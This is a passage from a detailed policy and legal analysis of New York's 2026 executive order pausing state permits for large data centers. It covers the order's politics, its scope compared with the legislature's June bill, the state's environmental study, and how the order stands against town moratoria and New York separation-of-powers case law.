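On 13 July, more than 30 state legislators and several community and environmental groups wrote to DEC, asking it to withhold any permits for the Stream project in Genesee County until the environmental and cultural reviews were complete. Hochul announced her order the next day. She must have prepared it before the letter arrived, but the letter shows that legislators kept pressing the administration after passing their bill.

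A member of Governor Kathy Hochul's staff told reporters that she had not simply signed the June bill because "the bill is complicated" and an order "felt like the fastest way to be able to act now", according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs data center moratorium executive order* (2026). Hughes (2026), in *Hochul puts one-year pause on large data centers in New York State*, reported that her office wanted to respond to residents' concerns more quickly than negotiations with the legislature would allow.

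Speed only partly explains why Hochul issued an order instead of signing the bill. Signing it would also have imposed a moratorium, so the order was faster only because she wanted the bill changed first. Her order covers fewer projects and omits many of the bill's other requirements.

Gonzalez, who had worked on the order with the governor's office, spoke at the signing and told Axios she was "really supportive" (*New York offers Democrats a roadmap for data center fight*, 2026). Heastie said Hochul had told him she was not looking to veto the bill, according to WAMC's *Hochul draws cheers, jeers over statewide data center moratorium* (2026).

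At the signing, Hochul talked mainly about electricity. She said hyperscale data centers were "truly threatening to outpace our grid's capacity" and driving up local bills (Leib, 2026, *New York Gov. Kathy Hochul announces moratorium on data centers*). She also said companies should build them only "in places that want them" and would still need local zoning approval. This kept part of her position from May, with the state setting standards and towns still able to refuse.

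She gave similar reasons at a Capitol roundtable on 16 July. "Progress shouldn't arrive with a higher utility bill," she said, and she also mentioned water and noise. According to WSKG's *Hochul pushes back as Trump blasts her data center moratorium* (2026), Barrett told the same meeting that at least 30 large data centers were in development and could together use as much power as New York City.

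President Donald Trump had called the order a "terrible decision" the day before and described the jobs and taxes New York would lose as "LIQUID GOLD". Hochul replied that she opposed handing over taxpayers' money without conditions. She predicted that companies would return to New York "on our terms" once it had clear rules.

Four days later she repeated the message in Kenmore, a village in the Town of Tonawanda. WLEA's *Governor Hochul’s Roundtable About Data Centers* (2026), a release from her office, lists Conrad, Zellner and Flynn among the participants, along with several residents and the mayor of North Tonawanda. Hochul said the state needed "breathing room" because it had more than 30 projects before it. She said that if she powered them all, "you would not be able to turn on the lights tomorrow" (BTPM, 2026).

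That was an exaggeration, since many of those projects may never open. But the visit, less than seven weeks after Tonawanda residents filled the planning board meeting, shows that she considered Tonawanda an important audience.

### Blakeman and the campaign

Hochul was running for reelection against Bruce Blakeman, the Republican executive of Nassau County. Blakeman had said in June that he opposed a moratorium because it was too broad and would make New York less competitive. He wanted officials to judge each application separately and let communities that supported a data center accept it if the developer offered them enough in return. Hochul had taken a similar position in May.

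After Hochul signed the order, it became a clear difference between her and Blakeman. Campbell reported in late October that Hochul had made the moratorium a centerpiece of her campaign and featured it in advertisements. Blakeman accused her of creating "a hostile atmosphere to businesses". In their debate, he asked what she had been doing for the past four years if she still needed time to work out a policy. The question was fair to ask of a governor who had long promoted AI, although much of the surge in requests to NYISO had come only in 2025.

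On 6 October Hochul visited a farm in East Fishkill with two Democratic members of Congress, Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Pat Ryan. She said communities should be able to decide whether to host data centers and cited the town's three-year moratorium as an example of local opposition, according to *Hochul defends data center permit pause after Hudson Valley farm roundtable* (2026).

In August, Siena Research Institute's *Siena Poll Of Likely New York State Voters* (2026) found that 52% of likely voters considered the order the right decision and 25% disagreed. Republicans supported it by 40% to 27%, exactly as they had supported a moratorium in June, so many of Blakeman's own voters disagreed with him. In September, Siena found that 63% of voters would not want a data center near their part of the state after the moratorium ended.

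The order probably won Hochul few votes by itself, and the 3 November election was not a referendum on data centers. In an October Quinnipiac University poll, only 2% of likely voters named AI data centers as the most important issue in their choice for governor, compared with 22% for the economy and 19% for the cost of living. Hochul's lead over Blakeman was 20 points in June and 10 in August, but the June poll covered registered voters and the August poll likely voters, so the difference is weak evidence of the order's effect.

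Hochul also avoided a fight with the largest technology companies. When Hochul signed the order, Julie Samuels, head of the trade group Tech:NYC, said twelve months was "far too long". By October Samuels was calling the order "a pretty moderate position" and preferred it to the legislature's bill.

### Why Hochul changed her mind

Laura Shindell, the New York director of Food & Water Watch, said the order came "as the direct result of immense public pressure", according to the Brooklyn Eagle. Her group had campaigned for a moratorium since before the February bill, so it had an interest in crediting public pressure. Hochul's office partly agreed, saying she had acted quickly because of residents' concerns. But several other factors also pushed her toward issuing the order.

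The governor most often cited pressure on the grid as her reason for the order. That pressure was real and explains why the state needed a policy on data centers, but it does not explain the order's timing. Most of the growth in NYISO's queue came before she called siting a local decision in May, and she had been working on electricity costs since January without wanting a moratorium.

The June bill explains the timing better. Until the legislature acted, Hochul could decline to comment on a proposal that might never reach her. Afterwards she had until the end of the year to sign, veto or renegotiate a bill her own party had passed. The Washington Examiner's *Hochul to sign one-year ban on data center construction* (2026) attributed her reversal to Democrats' overwhelming support for it. The order let her adopt the most popular part of the bill and keep negotiating the rest.

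The election made a veto politically riskier. The governorship and every seat in the legislature were on the ballot in November, and Bloomberg Government's *New York Lawmakers on Track to Halt Data Center Construction* (2026) reported that Democrats acknowledged the need to address voters' concerns about data centers before then. The New York Times' *New York Enacts Nation’s First Statewide Moratorium on Data Centers* (2026) also connected the order to the midterms, and said that rising utility bills worried state leaders most.

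The June poll showed Hochul leading Blakeman by 52% to 32% statewide but virtually tied with him upstate, where developers had proposed most of the large data centers. In the same poll, 53% of voters considered the cost of living the most important issue, which may be why she talked so much about bills. It is reasonable to infer that the election influenced her, but no one on her staff is known to have said so.

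National opposition to data centers probably mattered less. Inside Climate News' *New York Becomes First State in the Nation* cited a May Gallup poll in which nearly three-quarters of Americans, including more than 60% of Republicans, opposed building data centers in their area. Ocasio-Cortez and Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed a national moratorium earlier in the year. Semafor's *NY enacts data center moratorium* (2026) reported that progressive candidates in other states had used local opposition to win elections.

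Yet other Democratic governors had not followed the same national mood. Maine's legislature passed a moratorium before New York's did, and Governor Janet Mills vetoed it on 24 April. Mills said she would have signed it if it had exempted a project at a former mill in the town of Jay. The New York Times reported that the governors of Michigan and California had also sided with the industry. Hochul would not have been alone among Democratic governors if she had vetoed the June bill. Mills's veto also gave Hochul the chance to be the first governor to impose a statewide moratorium, which she mentioned repeatedly.

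Most likely, public opposition persuaded the legislature to pass a moratorium bill, which then forced Hochul to choose in an election year. The June poll would have made that choice easier. A more precise account is difficult because the bill, the poll and most of the town moratoria all came within about ten weeks of the order.

### Town laws or public opposition?

The governor's office drew the clearest link between the town moratoria and the order, saying that projects across the state were leading to a "patchwork" of local moratoriums (King, 2026, *Hochul order puts large data centers on hold in NY*). By this account, the town laws were part of the problem that a statewide policy would solve. Kate Boicourt of the Environmental Defense Fund similarly told Inside Climate News that setting rules one municipality at a time could push development from one place to another.

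A desire for uniform rules only partly explains the order. Towns kept their moratoria and could adopt more, so the patchwork of local rules remained. If Hochul had mainly wanted uniformity, she could have asked the legislature to limit what towns may do. At the signing, she focused on the grid, bills and natural resources.

Town moratoria may also have helped the statewide order by making the idea seem less extreme. By July, boards in rural and suburban towns had voted for moratoria, often unanimously. Some local officials also wanted the state to do more. Dan Panico, Brookhaven's Republican supervisor, asked state lawmakers to support a regional approach while his town's moratorium was pending. There is no direct evidence that the town votes or appeals like Panico's influenced Hochul.

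The case that public opposition in general influenced Albany is stronger, because opponents got results even in places without a town moratorium. Opponents in Tonawanda won a cosponsor for the June bill and a visit from the governor while the town's supervisor was still against a town law. Nicholson used Lansing's experience to argue for state action months after the town had withdrawn its proposal. In Genesee County, where the local development agency supported the data center, opponents got more than 30 legislators to write to DEC.

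The statewide order later influenced Tonawanda's own moratorium, which the town adopted on 3 August. An official told the town's public hearing that the measure "mimics Gov. Hochul's executive order", according to BTPM's *Tonawanda Town Board passes data center moratorium* (2026).

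## What the governor's order and the legislature's bill do

Executive Order 62 directs DEC to stop processing certain permit applications for large data centers until DPS finishes an environmental study. The June bill would bar DEC from approving large data centers for a year and would also set lasting rules on their electricity, water, labor and payments to host communities. In early December 2026 the study was still at an early stage, and Hochul had neither signed nor vetoed the bill.

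### Which data centers the order covers

The order defines a data center as a facility, or a group of facilities on the same or adjoining sites, that houses servers or related equipment for storing, processing or distributing data. According to Davis Polk, it must also have supporting systems such as specialized cooling or uninterruptible power supplies, run around the clock, and use, or be able to use, at least 50 MW.

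Under this wording, a developer could not avoid the pause by promising to run a 60 MW building at 45 MW, because the building could still consume 60 MW. Splitting a 90 MW project into two 45 MW buildings on neighboring lots should not work either. Davis Polk advises clients to consider redesigning projects to stay under 50 MW, but the whole site would have to stay under that limit.

The order exempts facilities used primarily for manufacturing, research, education or medical care. The research exemption includes quantum computing and biomedical work, and the education exemption covers accredited colleges and Empire AI, a consortium that provides computing power to New York's research institutions. Developers may argue over the word "primarily". TeraWulf told Lansing's zoning board in 2025 that its project was a computing research facility, and another company could make the same claim to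 DEC, though its case would be weak if it mainly rented computing power to commercial customers.

### What DEC must put on hold

DEC must hold all applications for discretionary permits to build or expand these data centers, including those filed after the order. Applications that DEC had determined to be complete before 14 July 2026 are exempt.

An application is complete when it contains enough information for DEC to review it, but DEC can still refuse the permit. Under SEQRA rules, an application for a project that needs environmental review is not complete until the lead agency has found no significant impact or accepted a draft impact statement. Many developers with applications pending in July would therefore have missed the cutoff.

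DEC may also require a written statement on whether an application relates to a data center before it finds the application complete (Kosek and Lee, 2026, *New York Imposes One-Year Moratorium On Data Center Construction*). This makes it harder for a developer to get a wetlands permit for an unspecified industrial building and disclose later that it will house servers.

The order expressly does not affect local permits and approvals. The pause also excludes data centers under 50 MW, according to the law firm Hodgson Russ's *Governor Hochul Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium in the U.S*. Kosek and Lee read the order as allowing DEC to renew existing permits for projects under construction, but advise developers to confirm this with the agency.

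Ministerial approvals can also continue. Davis Polk's examples are registrations and coverage under an existing general permit, which DEC writes in advance for a whole class of discharges. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Key Takeaways from New York Data Center Permitting Pause* (2026) lists some stormwater permits among those the order may hold up. These accounts are compatible because some projects can use a general stormwater permit while others need an individual one.

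### When the pause ends

Hochul's announcement, as reported by Axios, said the pause would last "up to one year," and *Why New York State put giant data centers on hold* (Randolph, 2026) also used that phrase. Under the order itself, DEC must hold applications until DPS submits a final GEIS and its findings.

Davis Wright Tremaine says the order sets no deadline for the GEIS, and Davis Polk calls the pause indefinite. Kosek and Lee call one year "a target" but also write that DPS must submit the final GEIS within 12 months. They may have confused this with the order's 12-month deadline for DEC to report on whether its water withdrawal rules need changing for data centers. Even if DPS had a deadline, missing it would not restart the permits.

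The order sets deadlines for related work on the electricity grid, but none of that work ends the pause. DPS had to hold a technical conference by 31 December 2026 and must publish a white paper on connecting large users by 12 February 2027. DPS must also consider a Grid Acceleration Fund, through which data centers would pay in advance for grid improvements and insure other customers against the cost of equipment that goes unused.

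### Three examples

If a developer applied in August 2026 for a permit to withdraw water for a 300 MW data center with evaporative cooling, DEC would have to hold the application. Local approvals and NYISO's study could go ahead, but the developer could not lawfully draw the water it needed. If the developer had applied earlier and DEC had found the application complete in early July, the review would continue. The exception would not cover an air permit application filed later, because it applies to each application rather than to the whole project.

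A 300 MW data center that needed no discretionary DEC permit could go ahead if it had its local approvals and a grid connection. Davis Wright Tremaine makes the same point about projects that rely only on local approvals. Such a project would be difficult to design because the developer would have to avoid regulated wetlands, use little water or buy it from a public system, and send wastewater to a public sewer. Backup power would probably be the hardest part, given the number of diesel generators a site that size could need. Few projects are likely to avoid the order this way, but town rules would be especially important for any that did.

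The order's 50 MW threshold applies to the whole data center, so whether it covers a 15 MW expansion depends on the size of the existing site. An expansion from 20 MW to 35 MW would fall outside the order. An expansion from 60 MW to 75 MW would be covered if the work needed a new discretionary permit. An expansion from 40 MW to 55 MW is less clear, but DEC would probably count the finished site, since the order covers data centers that "can consume" 50 MW.

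### How the June bill compares

The legislature passed the June bill as Assembly bill A11560, which replaced the Senate's S10642 on the day of the vote, according to LegiScan's *Legislative Research*. Some accounts wrongly give it the numbers of the February proposal for a three-year moratorium, S9144 and A10141.

The table compares the order with the bill's text, as printed in the New York State Senate's *Responsible Data Center Development Act* (2026).

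| | The order | The June bill |
|---|---|---|
| Size at which the pause applies | 50 MW | 20 MW |
| What DEC may not do | Process incomplete applications for discretionary permits | Issue any permit, registration or other approval |
| Length | Until DPS submits the final GEIS and findings | One year after the bill becomes law |
| Projects under way | Applications complete before 14 July 2026 can proceed | Exempts data centers already under construction, and renewals or changes to existing permits |
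| Renewable energy | DPS must consider making data centers fund clean power | From 5 MW: one-third of electricity from 2030, two-thirds from 2035, 90% from 2040 |
| Labor | No direct requirements; a separate state framework will cover wages and hiring | From 5 MW: prevailing wages or a union agreement, apprenticeships or training, and US-made iron and steel |
| Hearings | At least one on the statewide study | At least one for each large project, and at least five on the statewide study |

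The order is narrower than the bill in its size threshold and the kinds of approval it covers, and DLA Piper calls it the narrower measure. But the order could last longer, and it could stop some expansions that the bill would allow. The bill exempts changes to existing permits and large data centers that began construction before it takes effect. The second exemption seems to cover later additions to those data centers.

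The bill is stricter with a developer that has a complete application but has not started building. DEC can continue reviewing that application under the order but could not issue a permit under the bill. But the bill would let DEC process applications during the year and issue permits as soon as the year ended.

The bill's study might come too late to guide those permits. DEC would have 18 months to finish a statewide environmental report, so it could start issuing permits six months before the report was due. The order avoids this problem by keeping the pause in place until the study is done.

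Neither measure would stop a town from approving or refusing a data center. The bill's moratorium applies only to DEC. However, a project that a town wanted could still stall without a state permit.

### What the bill would require after the pause

Much of the bill would remain in force after the moratorium ended. At least three months before DEC approved a data center of 20 MW or more, the developer would have to hold a public hearing in the host community. Residents would get 30 days' notice, with details of the project's expected energy and water use and the public subsidies it had sought or received. These details could help towns that struggle to get information from developers.

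Utilities would have to create separate electricity, gas and water rates for large data centers, so that other customers would not pay for the upgrades and price increases those data centers cause. The utilities would have until 1 June 2030 to put the rates fully into effect.

New large data centers, and expansions of 20 MW or more, would also have to fund benefits for their host communities. The money could pay for residents' heat pumps, solar panels and batteries, and for local infrastructure such as drinking water systems. Data centers would also have to pay to prevent harm to local water supplies.

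Some rules would apply to smaller sites. A 15 MW expansion might fall outside both moratoria, but it would still have to meet the bill's labor standards, and the data center would have to meet the renewable energy standards.

In *Data Center Moratorium Executive Order Response*, Kelles calls the order "a step in the right direction" and urges Hochul to sign the bill as well. She argues that data centers under 50 MW can still do significant economic and environmental harm. She also prefers the bill's separate utility rates, which would be mandatory, to the order's instruction that DPS consider ways to protect customers.

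Kelles also says the bill requires a broader study, covering electronic waste, farmland and public health. That difference has since narrowed, because the state's draft plan for the GEIS includes farmland and public health.

### The environmental study so far

The Public Service Commission, which DPS staffs, published the draft scope in mid-September. A scope lists the subjects an impact statement will cover. The commission also formally found that its proposed action could significantly affect the environment.

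The local news site FingerLakes1.com reported in *New York data center review will examine utility costs* (2026) that the study would cover the construction and operation of large data centers and possible changes to grid connections and cost sharing. Its topics include water, air quality, noise and effects on disadvantaged communities. It would also consider alternatives, including taking no action.

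The public originally had until 20 October to comment. On 16 October, 56 legislators asked for a 120-day comment period and five public hearings, closer to what the June bill would require. Kelles warned in the New York State Senate's *Legislators Urge PSC To Allow More Time For Public Comment* (2026) that questions left out of the final scope "may never receive the scrutiny they deserve".

The commission allowed about two more weeks, to 4 November, the day after the election. Groups that rallied outside the commission's conference complained in a press release, readMedia's *STOP THE RUSH TO BUILD AI DATA CENTERS!* (2026), that the public still had no hearings at this stage. The order requires a hearing during the GEIS process, so the commission can still hold one later.

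Environmental groups also say the scope is too narrow. NRDC's *Protect New York from Data Center Threats* claims that the scope omits the effects of building and operating data centers, but this conflicts with FingerLakes1.com's account. The groups' argument about emphasis is stronger. According to readMedia's *Protect New Yorkers From AI Data Centers!* (2026), 24 groups told the commission that the plan focused on grid connections and should give DEC and the Department of Health defined roles. A study could list noise and air pollution as topics and still treat them superficially, and most experts on those subjects are outside the commission.

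DPS held its technical conference on 28 October, ahead of one of its deadlines. On 16 November the environmental law group Earthjustice asked for a second conference, on renewable energy. It said presenters at the first had assumed that fossil fuels would power data centers until 2035–2040, according to readMedia's *Experts and Advocates Tell Hochul* (2026). That assumption would be hard to reconcile with the June bill, which would require data centers to get a third of their electricity from renewable sources starting in 2030.

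No final scope or draft GEIS had been reported by early December. The commission still had to settle the scope, publish a draft for public comment, hold a hearing, and issue the final study and findings. It could finish by 14 July 2027, but with little room for delay. Opponents of data centers have reason to ask for a longer process, which could improve the study and would extend the pause.

### The bill in December 2026

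The bill had not yet reached Hochul's desk on 2 December, according to *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far Enough* (Dalban, 2026). That day, Gonzalez and more than 100 other New Yorkers urged her to sign it, according to a Food & Water Watch release carried by Targeted News Service. She had until the end of the year to act.

If the governor signed the bill unchanged in late December, its moratorium would run until late December 2027, more than five months past her one-year target. The bill would also immediately extend the state pause to projects between 20 MW and 50 MW. She could negotiate changes first, as New York governors often sign a bill after legislative leaders agree to amend it in the next session. Such a deal might let her keep the rules on rates or labor while weakening the moratorium.

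A veto would leave the order in force but block the bill's requirements for rates, renewable energy, labor and project hearings. Some of those requirements could return in another form, because Hochul has said she will seek legislation in 2027 on tax incentives for the largest data centers and on who pays for the infrastructure they need, according to Davis Wright Tremaine.

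## Is the order legally the same as a local moratorium?

*State's data center moratorium is reasonable*, an editorial in The Post-Journal of Jamestown, New York, called Hochul's order reasonable "for now" and "no different legally" from the moratoria on wind, solar and battery storage projects that towns and villages had adopted or extended over the previous year. It did not mention town moratoria on data centers, although at least 15 municipalities had a moratorium or ban in place when Hochul signed the order.

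The order has a similar purpose to a local moratorium but is legally different. A town board makes land-use law, while Hochul told state agencies how to handle permits that the legislature had already created. That difference affects how long each pause can last, who can get relief from it and what a developer would have to prove in court.

### The case for the comparison

The Town of Chautauqua, in the same county as Jamestown, is an example of what the editors had in mind. In July 2026 its board extended moratoria on wind, battery storage and commercial solar projects for another year while it finished a new zoning code, according to The Post-Journal's *Chautauqua town keeps moratoriums on energy projects* (2026). No developer had proposed a wind or battery project there. Karen Engstrom, a resident who spoke at all three hearings, welcomed the moratoria but warned the board that "the hard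 part is yet to come and that is writing of the laws".

Her warning applies equally to the state. Chautauqua is holding local applications while it writes zoning rules, and DEC is holding applications while DPS writes an environmental study. Both governments are keeping things as they are without yet deciding whether the projects can go ahead.

The order and the town moratoria also both rely on general powers. Towns adopt moratoria under their ordinary zoning powers. The state could argue that an agency with a duty to study environmental effects can likewise wait for a study before approving more projects of the same type.

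Holding the applications only "for now" is also legally sound. Gardiner lost its zoning moratorium in court because the town had made so little progress. A judge could reason similarly about the order if DPS stopped working on its study, since the study is the reason for holding the applications.

### Where they differ

The table compares the order with town moratoria on data centers, because the state has separate rules for large wind and solar projects.

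| | Town moratorium | The order |
|---|---|---|
| Source of power | Home rule and the zoning statutes | The governor's authority over state agencies, under existing environmental law |
| Who adopts it | An elected board, by vote | The governor alone |
| Steps before adoption | Public notice, a hearing and usually county review | None comparable; DPS must hold a hearing later, during its study |
| What it stops | Zoning approvals and building permits | Discretionary DEC permits |
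| Size threshold | Each town chooses: none in York, 0.5 MW in Winfield, 20 MW in Tonawanda | 50 MW |
| End date | Fixed in the local law | Whenever DPS submits its final study and findings |
| Hardship relief | Usually a variance or waiver | None known |
| Main legal test | Whether the town is genuinely planning, or faces an emergency if it relies on the police power | Whether the governor is carrying out the legislature's policy or making her own |

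According to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, a governor's executive orders are instructions to the state agencies under her control. Hochul's order assigns work to DEC, DPS and Empire State Development, the state's economic development agency. DLA Piper says that agency had 60 days to write a framework to help local governments negotiate with developers over matters such as infrastructure, local hiring and community funds.

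York's law applies directly to the public and carries fines or jail for violations, while the order creates no offense of its own. A developer that drew water or ran generators without a required DEC permit would be breaking environmental laws that predate the order.

Residents and developers also have more chance to influence a town's decision before it takes effect. In Saratoga County, the Town of Corinth (2026) held a hearing on battery and solar moratoria but could not vote that night because the county planning board had not yet responded. The Lewis County Planning Board (2026) reviewed the Town of Lewis's proposed twelve-month moratorium on solar, battery and wind projects. Hochul could act without a hearing or a vote. The state's later hearing can affect the study and the rules that follow, but not the decision to impose a pause.

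The two kinds of pause can also lead to opposite results for the same project. Tonawanda's moratorium covers data centers of 20 MW or more, according to BTPM, so it would stop a 30 MW project that the order does not cover. WAMC's *Hudson Valley residents dissatisfied with data center moratorium* (2026) reported that Orangetown's six-month moratorium does not apply to the operator DataBank's plan for a second data center, which was already before the planning board. Under the order, that plan's progress before a local board would not matter. If DataBank needed a discretionary DEC permit, the outcome would depend on whether DEC had found its application complete before 14 July.

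The clearest legal difference is that Hochul's order has no deadline. The New York Department of State tells towns that a moratorium must have a definite end date, and even East Fishkill's three-year moratorium has one. A town that halted applications "until our study is finished" would risk a lawsuit. If Hochul's order were legally the same as a town moratorium, a court could strike it down for lacking a deadline.

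Towns also usually let landowners seek relief, such as through the use variance in York's law. DLA Piper describes exemptions in the order for certain uses and for complete applications, but no hardship waiver. Without one, a developer with an expensive option on a site would have to redesign the project, wait, or sue.

### When a governor can act by order

New York's highest court set out the main test in a dispute about voter registration forms. In July 1984 Governor Mario Cuomo ordered state agencies that dealt with the public to offer the forms and help people fill them in. The chairman of the state Republican Party sued, arguing that the state constitution left voter registration to the legislature. In *Clark v. Cuomo*, Wachtler (1985) wrote for the majority that a governor violates the separation of powers only when he "acts inconsistently with the Legislature, or usurps its prerogatives".

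Cuomo's program passed that test. The legislature had already told the state election board to encourage voting and the county boards to distribute forms as widely as possible, so the court saw the order as a way of carrying out existing policy. But the judges forbade agencies to keep locked boxes for completed forms, because they thought this made an agency too much like a branch office of the election board.

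Wachtler contrasted the program with an order by an earlier governor, Hugh Carey, which the court had rejected in *Rapp v. Carey* in 1978. Carey's order required some state employees to disclose their finances and banned certain political and business activities. These rules went far beyond the state's existing law on conflicts of interest.

Judge Jasen's dissent in the voter registration case argued that an executive order needs specific authority from the legislature. He pointed out that legislators had considered similar registration programs several times without passing them. The majority replied that a bill's failure is too ambiguous to count as disapproval. A decade later, the New York Court of Appeals again emphasized the "great flexibility" governors have in carrying out legislative policy in *Bourquin v. Cuomo*.

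Under these cases, Hochul's lawyers would start with SEQRA, in which the legislature told agencies to study projects before approving them. The order does not change the standards for an air or water permit. It makes applicants wait for the study, and the state could describe that wait as a decision about which work agencies do first.

A developer would rely on the 1978 case and argue that no existing statute makes a water permit wait for a grid study. The order's stated reasons would help that argument. Thompson Hine's *New York Hits Pause on Hyperscale Data Centers* lists electric reliability, consumers' utility costs, grid capacity and water use. The law firm Foley & Lardner says the order expressly states that ordinary New Yorkers should not bear the cost of grid upgrades for large users. That is a reasonable policy, but DEC's permit programs do not set electricity rates.

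Both sides could cite the June bill. The state would say that both houses voted for a pause on DEC permits, so Hochul was hardly acting against the legislature's wishes. A developer would reply that the bill set a one-year limit and protected projects already under construction, while Hochul's pause is open-ended and lacks that protection. But an unsigned bill is not law, so the order can't violate it. The state probably has the better argument as long as the pause remains tied to an active study.

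### The limit on agencies

A second case, *Boreali v. Axelrod* (1987), limits what agencies can do with broad powers. The state's Public Health Council had authority over matters affecting public health, and in 1987 it issued rules against smoking in many indoor public places. Legislators had introduced about 40 bills on the subject since 1975, but none had passed both houses. The Court of Appeals held that the council had exceeded its authority.

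The court objected that the council had weighed health against business interests without guidance from the legislature, though it did not dispute the dangers of smoking. The rules exempted bars and restaurants with 50 seats or fewer, and businesses could get waivers for financial hardship. None of these exceptions had a basis in public health, so the court saw them as political compromises that elected legislators should make. It also considered the legislature's failure to agree and found the rules more social and economic than technical.

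The court said that none of these circumstances would have been enough on its own. In 2016, the New York Court of Appeals called the case the "touchstone" for deciding whether an agency's rules go too far. It did so in *Matter of NYC C.L.A.S.H., Inc. v New York State Off. of Parks*, which upheld the parks agency's restrictions on smoking in state parks.

A developer could make similar objections to Hochul's order. The order exempts facilities used mainly for manufacturing, research, education or medical care, although a 60 MW university data center strains the grid as much as a 60 MW commercial one. The state might answer that those institutions provide public benefits, but weighing those benefits against demand on the grid is the sort of judgment the court in the smoking case left to legislators.

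In other ways the order is easier to defend than the smoking rules. DEC works under detailed permit statutes as well as SEQRA, whereas the health council had only a very general grant of power. The subjects of the state's study are more technical, and DPS has expertise in electricity. The legislature was not deadlocked, since it had passed a moratorium bill within months of first considering one. The order is also temporary and does not tell any business how to operate. If DEC or DPS adopted permanent data center rules after the study without a new statute, those rules would be easier to challenge under the smoking case.

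### Permit deadlines and other openings for a lawsuit

Under home rule, a town can override parts of the state's Town Law, including the planning board's deadline for acting on subdivision applications. The governor has no equivalent power to change a statute by executive order, although she can temporarily suspend some laws during a declared disaster.

State law also sets deadlines for DEC. The agency generally has 15 days, or longer for some federal programs, to tell an applicant whether an application is complete. If it misses that deadline, the application can become complete by default. Other deadlines then apply to the decision itself. If a developer's application became complete in September 2026, the order would require DEC to hold it even though the statute required a decision. That developer would have one of the strongest cases against the order.

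Few developers are likely to be in that position soon. DEC can meet the first deadline by replying that an application is incomplete, as most will be until the developer has an accepted draft impact statement. The conflict will become more common if the pause lasts long enough for more developers to finish those drafts.

Davis Wright Tremaine identifies several other unsettled questions, including whether the order amounts to a new regulation issued without formal rulemaking. New York agencies normally have to publish proposed rules and take comments, but the statute that requires this does not treat the governor as an agency. A developer would therefore have to argue that DEC is in effect applying a 50 MW rule of its own.

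The firm also asks whether developers with existing approvals or large investments have vested rights. Few developers with incomplete DEC applications are likely to have them, because a developer that still lacks a necessary state permit has probably not built much.

A developer could also claim unequal treatment. If DEC found one developer's application complete on 13 July and a neighbor's identical application complete on 15 July, only the first could proceed. The state's cutoff is easier to justify than the distinction between types of application in New Windsor's moratorium, because developers with complete applications have already supplied the information DEC needs, and any cutoff will separate some similar applications.

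No lawsuit against the order had been reported by early December 2026. The usual four-month deadline for challenging the order itself in an Article 78 proceeding passed in mid-November, but a later applicant could argue that its own four months began when DEC put its application on hold. Developers may be reluctant to sue while the June bill is pending, because Hochul could take away most of the benefit of winning by signing it. The bill would add a new article to the Environmental Conservation Law, according to Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium*, so its one-year moratorium would not depend on the governor's own powers.

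Foley & Lardner reports that some lawyers compare the order to Hochul's handling of congestion pricing, a toll for driving into central Manhattan. She halted the toll in June 2024, weeks before its planned start, and opponents of the halt sued. The toll began at a lower rate in January 2025, before the courts had settled whether she had the power to stop it. The comparison is imperfect because a statute authorized the toll, whereas no statute requires DEC to approve data centers.

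### Towns have less power over wind and solar

The editorial's choice of wind and solar projects weakens its comparison, because New York has taken much of the decision about large ones away from towns. According to Legal Pathways to Deep Decarbonization, an online collection of climate laws, a state office approves renewable energy projects above 25 MW. The office's permit replaces most local approvals, and New York courts have described the system as "an entirely new regime" that reviews environmental impacts separately from SEQRA.

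Developers must still follow the substance of local laws, such as noise limits or minimum distances from homes, unless the state finds them "unreasonably burdensome". The New York State Bar Association calls this power to override local law the most significant and controversial part of the system. The legislature moved the system into the Public Service Law in 2024, and *N.Y. Pub. Serv. Law § 144* (2024) requires the siting office and DPS to enforce permit conditions.

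The test for overriding a local law has also changed. Under the older process for power plants, the state considered existing technology and ratepayers' needs or costs, according to Mondaq's *New York State Office of Renewable Energy Siting Sets Precedent*. Under the newer process for renewable projects, it considers the state's climate targets and the project's environmental benefits. A town with strict wind rules therefore has to contend with a statewide policy favoring wind farms.

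A late moratorium did little for the Town of Sanford, in Broome County. By late 2019, the evidentiary hearing on the proposed 125 MW Bluestone wind farm had closed, and the examiners had recommended state approval. The town then passed a local law to halt the project for further study. The state siting board refused to consider the law, and an appeals court upheld that refusal in October 2021, according to New York Appellate Digest's *IN APPROVING A WIND TURBINE INSTALLATION THE STATE BOARD ON ELECTRIC GENERATION* (2021).

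The court was concerned about delay, and Hodgson Russ' *Third Department Upholds Siting Board Rejection of Local Law* quotes it as warning that towns could otherwise "prolong or waylay the process" by passing stricter laws well into a review. The ruling was about timing, so it did not decide what would happen if a town adopted a moratorium before a developer applied. Even then, a moratorium on local permits would have limited effect, because a large wind developer does not need most of them.

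Local moratoria are therefore most useful against smaller wind and solar projects and standalone batteries, which generally still need local approval. The town of Chautauqua could use its moratorium to stop a 5 MW solar farm, but a developer with a 100 MW project could seek approval from the state instead.

New York has no state siting office for data centers like the one it has for large wind farms. If a town refuses to rezone land for a 300 MW data center, the developer can sue or look for another town, but it can't ask a state official to override the town's zoning. State siting officials might review a large power plant built next to a data center, but their approval of the plant would not change the data center's zoning. Town boards therefore have more power over data centers than over large wind farms.

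### Carroll's four moratoria

Carroll, a town near Jamestown, shows how uneven that power can be. *Carroll approves wind, BESS, data center moratoriums* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that the town board unanimously approved moratoria in August 2026 on large wind projects, battery storage, green hydrogen (fuel made with renewable electricity) and data centers. The lengths and any size limits of the four moratoria are unknown.

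The vote partly supports the editorial, because officials in the newspaper's own county used the same tool for data centers as for energy projects. Carroll's supervisor, Tim Burkett, planned one committee of residents to suggest future laws on all four subjects, and he wanted members who understood the technologies or were willing to learn about them.

The four moratoria would have different effects. A company planning a 125 MW wind farm in Carroll could apply to the state and ask it to set aside any unreasonably burdensome local rule. A company planning a 125 MW data center would need the town's approval, and Hochul's order would also hold up any discretionary DEC permit it needed. Carroll's moratorium could still block the data center even if the state finished its study and ended its pause.

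Burkett's committee would help the town show a court that it was planning. It would help more if it produced draft zoning before the moratoria expired, though its volunteers will have to cover four technical subjects at once. Carroll might do better to write the data center rules first, because the town has the final say on them.

### The fracking warning

The editorial's main worry was that a reasonable pause could turn into a ban, as it did with fracking. It began its account in the summer of 2011, when DEC proposed stricter conditions for drilling. The process had begun three years earlier:

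- July 2008: Governor David Paterson tells DEC to update its 1992 environmental study of oil and gas drilling. DEC holds off on permits for high-volume fracking in the meantime.
- September 2009: DEC publishes a draft study.
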